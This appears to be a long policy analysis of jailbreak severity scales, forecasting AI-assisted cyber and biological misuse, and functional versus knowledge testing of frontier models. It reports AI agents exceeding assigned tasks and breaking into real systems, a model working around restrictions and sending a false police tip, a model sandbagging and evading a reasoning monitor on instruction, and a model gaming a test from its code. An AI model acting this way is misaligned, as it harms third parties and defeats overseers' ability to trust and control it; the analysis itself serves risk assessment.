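CNAS published its own proposal four days before Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5. The proposal recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess it on four axes. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long agent task. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

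Depth is a valuable addition because an intrusion into a company network can take dozens of steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer may be of little use for it. Anthropic's scale could reflect this only indirectly, through capability gain or breadth. But CNAS's "unlocks" axis combines harm and uplift. It runs from minor or already available capabilities to severe harms that were previously out of reach, so a dangerous but widely available capability doesn't fit neatly anywhere on it.

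CNAS does not add its axes into a score. By contrast, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10 from a weighted sum:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of AI companies, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and fidelity measures output quality. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. With a fidelity of zero, it would still score 4.55. The formula has no term for harm or for what attackers could already do, so finding Log4Shell would score the same in 2021 and today. This is reasonable if the purpose is to reward researchers for finding widespread weaknesses, but the score is a poor guide to uplift.

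| Quantity | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Part of "unlocks" | Not scored |
| Harm if the misuse succeeds | No separate axis | Part of "unlocks" | Not scored |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Subjects |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion | Not scored |
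| Availability to attackers | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Number of models affected | Not scored | Not scored | Vendors and models |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | Separate ratings | Score out of 10 |

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) has a much wider scope, covering data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), misaligned agents and other weaknesses in AI systems as well as jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, version 0.8 has a numerical score with exploitability factors and also works with SSVC's decision trees. Its initial focus is on the security risks of AI agents, so it is better suited to a company asking how an attacker could turn its own agent against it. The attacker may not need any new knowledge if they can control an agent that already has the company's passwords, so uplift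 matters less than what the agent can access.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so uplift remains part of the assessment.

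The Forum's involvement also gives the idea wider backing. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the group's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include both the company behind the June report and the company whose model it concerned. But all six have an interest in how the scale rates jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain any standard, and compares the alternative to software vendors scoring their own flaws. CNAS's plan for government testers would address the same concern, at least for the jailbreaks that matter most to national security.

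### When a bypassed safeguard yields nothing useful

Many jailbreak tests measure only whether the model refuses. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of the five tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but a failed refusal does not show that the answer would have helped anyone cause harm.

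Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many low-risk requests, and some benign ones, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Someone who gets past a classifier in this "safety margin" has found a real weakness in it, but may have obtained only help that Anthropic would have been willing to give.

In other cases, the model answers a dangerous request but the answer is useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that earlier tests often overestimated how well jailbreaks work because they gave credit for vague or poor answers. Its 346-question benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused, so a model that agrees to help but offers only generalities gets a low score. Some jailbreaks also made the model less capable. GPT-4 did substantially worse on an ordinary multiple-choice exam when the researchers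 applied several of the techniques to harmless questions.

That loss of ability may be much smaller in current models. PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models* summarises a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei, which reports that frontier models keep most of their capabilities under sophisticated jailbreaks. Developers can no longer assume that a complicated jailbreak will spoil the output. Graders still can't assume that a specific, convincing answer is correct, because a model can give a precise dose or memory address that is wrong.

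In cybersecurity, testers can run the code a jailbroken model writes instead of judging its text. Suppose they ask the model for exploits for 100 flaws. It agrees to 95 of the requests, but only 30 of the exploits work, and an open model can already build 25 without a jailbreak. Measured by refusals, the jailbreak would have a 95% success rate, while the capability gain would appear to be five exploits. The difference in totals could understate the gain, because the models may succeed on different flaws. If their successes overlapped on only 15 flaws, the jailbreak would give an attacker who already had the open model 15 new exploits.

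## Can the likelihood of AI misuse be estimated as EPSS estimates exploitation?

The jailbreak scales rate what a technique offers an attacker, but they do not estimate how likely anyone is to use it. EPSS uses records of past attacks to estimate how likely a software flaw is to be exploited. A similar forecast for AI misuse would need a clearly defined event to predict, many past cases, sensors to detect new ones, and updates frequent enough to keep up with attackers.

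| What the forecast needs | Software flaws (EPSS) | AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI-assisted biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined event | An attempt to exploit a numbered flaw within 30 days | No agreed meaning of "AI-assisted" | Clear for a completed attack, unclear for preparation |
| Many labelled cases | About 12,000 exploited flaws a month | Hundreds of banned accounts, but few well-documented attacks | Almost none |
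| Sensors | Decoy machines, network sensors and detection software | They see the attack but rarely what wrote it | None that would reliably catch preparation |
| Frequent updating | Daily | Possible, but attackers' tools change within months | Almost nothing to update with |

EPSS scores individually numbered software flaws, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. AI misuse has no comparable list. Forecasters could score each model instead, but there are far fewer models, and people can misuse each one in many ways. Forecasters would also have to decide how much AI help counts, since one attacker might only ask a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email while another uses an agent that breaks into a network by itself.

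Detecting AI misuse with sensors is a harder problem. A decoy machine records the traffic that reaches it, but that traffic can be the same whether a model or a person wrote the exploit. AI developers can see what users ask their models to do, but they seldom see whether an attack worked, and they see nothing when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

### What the cyber evidence counts

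The most reassuring figure comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people discovered with the help of AI. That is close to the overall 1.4% ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws in the same six months. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, wrote in July that the findings add nuance to warnings of a "vulnpocalypse".

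But VulnCheck classified the flaws by how they were found, not by how attackers exploited them. Whoever exploited the 14 may not have used AI, and an attacker who used a model to exploit a flaw that a person had found would not be counted. So we can learn little about misuse from the 1.3%, although it is decent evidence that AI-discovered flaws are not unusually attractive to attackers. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The figure may also rise, since the median flaw took 80 days from publication to reach VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws.

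VulnCheck's totals are more relevant. If AI had been helping many attackers exploit new flaws, more flaws should have come under attack soon after publication. About 200 came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. These totals would not show whether attackers used AI to hit more victims through the same flaws.

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

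Google's evidence is the most specific. As of its September review, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes one, called exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Google found it on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. Attackers had also used two other AI frameworks, one during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector and one to scan organisations across Asia.

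These descriptions of tools do not show how many attacks occurred. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. The operator certainly used AI, but the server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and planting back doors, and some or all of the stolen data could have been obtained with those.

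Riley also describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that used PaperCut print servers. It began four days after the flaws became public, and investigators believe the attackers used language models to write the exploits. That is plausible, because security researchers had done the same within a day, but it is still an inference. Someone had also been exploiting the flaws before they were disclosed.

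The NCSC has published no figure for the "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. The claim is based on incidents that organisations reported, in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", tools originally built for authorised security testing. Reports can increase because there are more attacks or because more people know what to look for. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so quieter ones may be missing from the reports.

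The reports also don't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but it also says that they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little. If a gang that used to make 100 attacks a month by hand now made 120 with an AI agent, a count of AI-assisted attacks would rise from 0 to 120, although AI had added only 20.

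Total demand for security companies' help could show whether attacks are increasing overall. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms cannot keep up and blame AI, though others disagree. These reports are consistent with a real increase in attacks but provide little evidence about its cause.

### What a developer can see

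*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each user's risk based on their threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

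Anthropic could see the requests, so there is no question that AI was involved. But it selected these 832 from a larger group it had banned, because it knew enough about their activities to classify them. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the scores cannot be used as EPSS scores are.

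Anthropic cannot observe some other attackers at all. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, cites an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some of these groups use older open models such as DeepSeek's. One attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a flaw after 90 minutes.

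A modest forecast for cyberattacks still looks possible. Firms that investigate intrusions could record in every case whether they found an AI agent's prompts, logs or configuration files. Forecasters could then predict the monthly share of cases with such traces, which would have a clear definition and a known denominator. This share would undercount careful attackers. It would also describe cybercrime as a whole, so it would be much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model.

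### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Biological attacks of any kind are rare. The best-known cases in the United States are the 1984 salad bar poisonings in Oregon and the 2001 anthrax letters, both long before language models. A forecasting model trained on a record with no AI-assisted attacks would always predict zero, and it would look perfectly accurate until the first such attack. If the record contained a single attack, the model could only learn the peculiarities of that case.

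The record can't test a forecast either. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic from an engineered virus from 0.15% to 1.0%, a nearly sevenfold increase. But the chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be about 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone tell which rate was right.

A shorter record rules out even less. An event with a 63% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of not happening for three years in a row. By the usual statistical standard, three years without an attack therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 63%. Nobody believes the risk is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the record. Most of the record would also cover models much weaker than today's.

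Some attempts would also leave no public trace. A person who gave up after months of failed laboratory work might never be noticed. If police stopped a plot, they might keep the details secret. Investigators could not tell from the pathogen whether its maker had asked a chatbot for help.

Forecasters could instead look at more frequent events, such as suspicious orders to DNA-synthesis companies or accounts banned for asking about pathogens. Aviation regulators learn from near misses in a similar way, but they know a good deal about how near misses turn into crashes. Nobody knows how many suspicious orders there are for each serious attempt, and the people who get caught may be the least capable.

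### How ranking by probability can hide a catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of probability would be a poor guide on its own. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Misuse | Chance in the next year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud against a retailer | 90% | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| Ransomware attack on a hospital group | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |
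| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

A team that ignored everything less than 10% likely would dismiss the pandemic, which accounts for about 99% of the expected harm. If the pandemic were 100 times less likely, its expected harm would still equal that of the ransomware attack.

Security teams face this problem less often because the harm from most flaws varies much less and because they can usually recover from a mistake. They are also supposed to consider the likely impact alongside an EPSS score, and that step would be even more important in a version of EPSS for AI misuse.

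Multiplying probability by harm fixes the ranking but makes it depend on a probability that can't be checked against past cases. If one analyst put the chance of the pandemic at 0.01% and another at 1%, their estimates of expected harm would be $100 million and $10 billion. In practice, the probability comes from expert judgement or from models of how an attack would unfold.

### Asking 272 experts

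*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

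The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities, which include weapons development and cyber-offence, was 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, the estimates for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The definition of a catastrophe is also loose, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. Two experts who both answered 20% might therefore have been thinking of different events, such as a pandemic and a stock market crash.

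The categories also overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the other six each had a 5% chance, and all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89%. If the risks all led to the same few disasters, the chance could be far lower. The survey does not establish which case is closer to the truth, so adding up its figures would not give a reliable total risk.

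The experts disagreed a good deal, though the averages don't show it. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's average, so it can be narrow even when individual estimates are far apart. The experts also put substantial probability on both the middle and the top of the scale, which Saeri and colleagues interpret as uncertainty about how large the harm would be.

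Delphi panels can reduce misunderstandings, but they can't supply missing evidence. The experts and forecasters who overestimated the models' benefit in the Cambridge laboratory trial learned of their error within months, but the panel's estimates of catastrophe may never be fairly tested. Those estimates are more useful for deciding which broad risks deserve attention than for judging how much risk one new model adds.

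### Building an estimate from the steps of an attack

In quantitative risk modelling, experts estimate parts of the risk separately. The cyber study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, who work with the AI risk organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, each divided into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Estimators first consider the attack without advanced AI. They then judge how the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, or BountyBench, which uses flaws from real bug-reporting programmes. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

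This links a test result to a change in risk, which EPSS does not attempt. When a new model scores higher, analysts can update the estimate without waiting for an attack. They can also see which step accounts for a change and argue about that step.

Linking a score to risk still takes judgement, and small disagreements about individual steps compound. If one expert gives each step of a six-step attack a 60% chance of success and another gives it 80%, their estimates for the whole attack are about 5% and 26%. Righetti's biological model has a similar problem on a larger scale. The reviewers' central estimates were fairly close to Righetti's, but the 90% range, from 0.15% to 13% a year, is wide enough to support very different policies.

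Records of misuse could narrow some of these ranges in cybersecurity. Guru and colleagues classified the banned users' activities with the same ATT&CK catalogue and found that 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, the later stage of an attack that spreads from one machine to others inside a network. A risk model that assumed most attackers already relied on AI for lateral movement would have been wrong about these users. The records can't show how much Claude raised the users' chance of success, which would still have to be measured in trials.

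In biology, researchers can use laboratory trials to correct the estimates for growing cells or assembling DNA, but no experiment can show how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and Righetti's estimate depends heavily on that number.

### A register of confirmed misuse

Governments could at least record known cases of AI misuse. Like CISA's KEV catalogue, an AI register could exclude research demonstrations, such as a jailbreak that produced an alarming answer for a researcher. An entry would need evidence of a real attempt to cause harm and evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work, such as recovered prompts or a developer's records.

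Some known cases would pass easily, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attackers had Claude Code carry out much of the operation and compromised government targets in several countries. Exploit_agent would probably pass too. The PaperCut campaign would be a weaker entry because its use of AI is only inferred. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents, including one with an operator whom investigators assessed with only moderate confidence. A register should therefore give a level of confidence for each entry, along with the model used, the steps it performed and whether the attack succeeded.

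No single organisation could compile a full record of AI misuse. A developer may know what an attacker asked for, while the firm that investigates the break-in knows what was stolen. Combining their information would require a body that both trust with confidential material, perhaps CISA or the NCSC. Developers also have a reason not to report misuse, since every entry would be bad publicity. If reporting were voluntary, the company that looked hardest for misuse and reported it most openly would appear to have the most dangerous models.

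CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue shows how incomplete such a list can be even with established reporting. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attacks on its decoy machines using 61 of the newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in KEV. Seventy-nine different sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own list. CISA has criteria besides exploitation for listing a flaw, so not every omission is an oversight, but anyone compiling a register of AI misuse would start with fewer sources and have a harder question to answer.

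The register would mostly miss attackers who run open models privately and spies who avoid detection. Johnson reports that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes attacks harder to connect. For biology, much of the register would have to be confidential, because a useful description of how someone nearly succeeded could help the next attacker. The most valuable entries would describe failed and interrupted attempts, which could show researchers where real attackers get stuck and whether a model helped them past that point.

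## Should safety decisions rest on functional tests, knowledge tests or both?

Because there are so few recorded attacks to learn from, developers have to judge a new model mainly by testing it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's danger in biology mostly on knowledge tests and its danger in cybersecurity mostly on functional tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was dangerous in biology, whereas it had seen the model break into well-protected software.

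### What counts as crossing a threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies two levels, High and Critical, to biology and chemistry as one category and to cybersecurity as another. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

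| Threshold | Operative words | Actor | Baseline | Amount of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds | None given | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
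| OpenAI High, biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Enough to create a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert, or the model alone | None given | Enough to create a novel threat |
| OpenAI High, cyber | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None given | "Existing", with no date | None given |
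| OpenAI Critical, cyber | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | The model alone | None given | A level of ability instead |

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

The vaguest part of Anthropic's lower threshold is the amount of uplift. The word "significantly" doesn't settle whether a model that raised beginners' chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2% would cross it. The higher threshold is much more precise. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. But this threshold is very hard to test, because a realistic trial would need several such teams.

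Anthropic has no cyber threshold in this policy, so a Claude model could match Astra's hacking ability without crossing any of its thresholds. Anthropic does restrict cyber misuse in other ways, such as the classifiers on Fable 5. OpenAI's Critical cyber level doesn't involve a human user, so testers can check it by running the model. OpenAI does name an actor for a lower level of cyber risk. The middle tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, requires substantial uplift to "small organizations".

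At Google DeepMind, the actor and the amount of help depend on the harm scenario and test cut-off the company chooses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave Google DeepMind's policy 20% and criticised discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%.

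Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on their written commitments, not their practice, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions and left "material uplift" undefined. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed, but the new one uses "significantly" without a measurable condition.

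### How evidence became a decision in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. OpenAI compares each score with a cut-off based on how well human experts do. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculates what the score would be if every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Cut-off for High |
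|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, although OpenAI thinks the last two may be saturated. It passed the tacit knowledge test only after the adjustment for refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and about 16 refusals. Astra would probably also have passed if the refusals had been excluded, because 38 out of about 44 is roughly 86%, which is above the cut-off.

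OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that laboratory uplift studies may change this classification. This is a fair use of knowledge tests, because OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but that a high score on them does not establish one.

For the Critical level in biology, Astra had to predict the results of real experiments, such as how mutations change the function of a human protein. It scored below the cut-off on all four tests, including 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 on the protein test. OpenAI calls these cut-offs preliminary, and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. If the cut-offs are too high, OpenAI could have underrated the model.

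Anthropic made similar judgements. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. The November decision mattered more in practice, because Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections for models at the lower threshold, whereas a model over the higher one would need protections covering more kinds of use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because no public trial has measured how much a model helps an expert team design something new.

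On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It kept testing and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

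The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts told Astra to compromise a widely used browser and supervised it for safety, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the version it had attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

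Irregular used Astra to find previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This conflicts with OpenAI's own result less than it seems to, because a successful attack proves that the model is capable of one, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. But OpenAI's threshold requires either exploits in "many" hardened systems, without saying how many, or a new strategy carried out from start to finish. The rating is sensible as a precaution, and the UK institute's later network test supports it, but someone who read "many" more strictly could have asked for more examples.

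### The case for functional tests

Most of the thresholds describe something a person or a model could accomplish, so a functional test measures the relevant outcome much more directly than a knowledge test does. The Cambridge trial showed that it was unsafe to infer a beginner's success from the VCT scores of 2025 models.

Knowledge scores can also miss progress. In SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI summarises, Astra scored about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). But when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

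The other argument is that relying on knowledge tests can lead to needless restrictions. Nearly every leading model now beats the experts on the VCT, so a company that restricted models for doing so would restrict nearly all of them, including any that gave beginners no real help. Restricting those models would deny biologists answers to legitimate questions without making anyone safer. In cybersecurity, a restriction can even reduce safety by keeping a model from people who would use it to fix flaws. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to defensive work and to tasks with no obvious link to security.

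Restrictions also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during research takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A developer should want good evidence before keeping such restrictions indefinitely.

### Why functional tests cannot settle everything

Human trials are slow. According to METR, the Cambridge trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, mainly because they had to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. A second trial would be quicker, and adding another model to it would be fairly easy. But an eight-week trial that began when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September would have ended in late October, with the analysis still to come, and by November OpenAI already had GPT-6.2 Astra.

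METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than finding money, and suggests that companies pool their funding to support specialist teams. It warns that trials of expert teams will be harder to run than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Trials are therefore least available for the thresholds that cover novel weapons.

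Weak elicitation can make any functional result look too reassuring. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the effect was probably small. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The drawback is that a model can change a great deal in six months.

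A trial soon after release can also miss later improvements. METR points out that users may need time to learn to work with a new model, and that other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful.

A model could also hide its ability on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. Low scores on both knowledge tests and functional tests are therefore less reassuring.

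Small samples are another weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives beginners serious help. Its trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 36% chance of detecting such help, which is about the same as the Cambridge trial's chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If the trial finds nothing, the probability of serious help falls only to about 14%. If the chance of detection were 95%, the same result would lower the probability to 1.3%.

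Ethical limits also restrict biological tests to harmless substitutes. OpenAI's coronavirus test, for example, used existing viral proteins with no new mutations, attached to particles that could not reproduce. OpenAI accepts that these restrictions make the test less relevant to the threat than the work it stands in for.

Cybersecurity avoids much of this, but a realistic cyberattack can harm people outside the test.

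### When the test itself does harm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. To test whether other models would do the same, OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest tasks with decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

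OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some training for two weeks and requiring stronger isolation for any work where a model runs code. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

Anthropic described further cases in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During evaluations and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

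Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that is entirely offline and prevents agents from installing extra software. A real attacker would have internet access and could install software, so the scores may understate what Astra could do for that attacker. For the browser test, OpenAI kept web access and had experts watch the model, which gives more realistic results but takes far more staff time.

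A successful functional test can also produce a dangerous record. Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test meant to involve only known ones. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, but until a fix is available, a record of that test contains working instructions for an attack. Knowledge tests pose a milder risk of this kind because their questions can be hazardous.

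These incidents support running fewer, better-contained functional tests and saving the riskiest ones for models that simpler tests cannot show to be safe. They are a poor reason to abandon functional testing, because the same models would be at least as dangerous if released before anyone had discovered what they would do.

### Starting with the cheap tests

OpenAI already uses a staged design. It runs automated tests, with cut-offs fixed in advance, on every new model its framework covers. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

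Running automated tests first saves the expensive deep dive for uncertain cases, but each stage adds a chance to miss something. If the automated tests flag 95% of dangerous models and the deep dive correctly identifies 80% of those, together they catch only 76%. The automated tests should therefore flag models readily. OpenAI's group may end its review if a model stays below the automated cut-offs, so a cut-off that is too high could keep a dangerous model from reaching the better test.

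A broken test can have the same effect. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some early versions of a model inferred from the phrase "single_true" in the test software that only one would. Astra scored 0.0%, although anyone who knew there was one right answer could have got about 20% by guessing. That score would have been a poor basis for skipping a deep dive, and OpenAI has retired the test.

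A company's actions between the stages also matter a great deal. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical ability, then spent about three weeks determining whether the model had it. If the later tests had ruled it out, OpenAI could have lifted the restrictions. This approach works well in cybersecurity because the second stage is short. In biology, restrictions could last for a year or more while researchers set up a trial.

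Staged testing also fails when every model triggers the second stage, as now happens with the VCT. METR proposes instead running trials on a schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check what scores on the cheaper tests mean. If a trial found that a model gave beginners no meaningful help, a developer could treat later models with similar scores as less worrying until the next trial. That inference would be risky if the scores were saturated, since two models with the same score could give laboratory advice of very different quality. The cheaper tests should therefore include tasks that leading models still fail.

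METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can reverse. A developer that hosts its own model might therefore accept a few months of higher risk, while one that publishes the weights should wait for the trial.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A company can err by restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) or by releasing a harmful one without enough protection (a missed danger). If a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, restricting the model is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. If a missed danger would be only ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 9%.

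In the earlier example, the weak trial left a 14% chance of serious help, so the developer should keep the restriction at either ratio. The strong trial left a 1.3% chance, which would justify lifting the restriction at ten to one but not quite at 100 to one. Even an excellent trial may therefore be too weak to clear a model if the possible harm is a pandemic, while a moderate one could settle a question about ordinary cybercrime.

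The evidence needed also depends on the restriction. Blocking a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses hardly hinders biologists, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Halting a model's development is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. OpenAI reflects this by asking for stronger safeguards at Critical than at High, but it does not say how likely the danger must be before either level applies.

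### Who should have to prove what?

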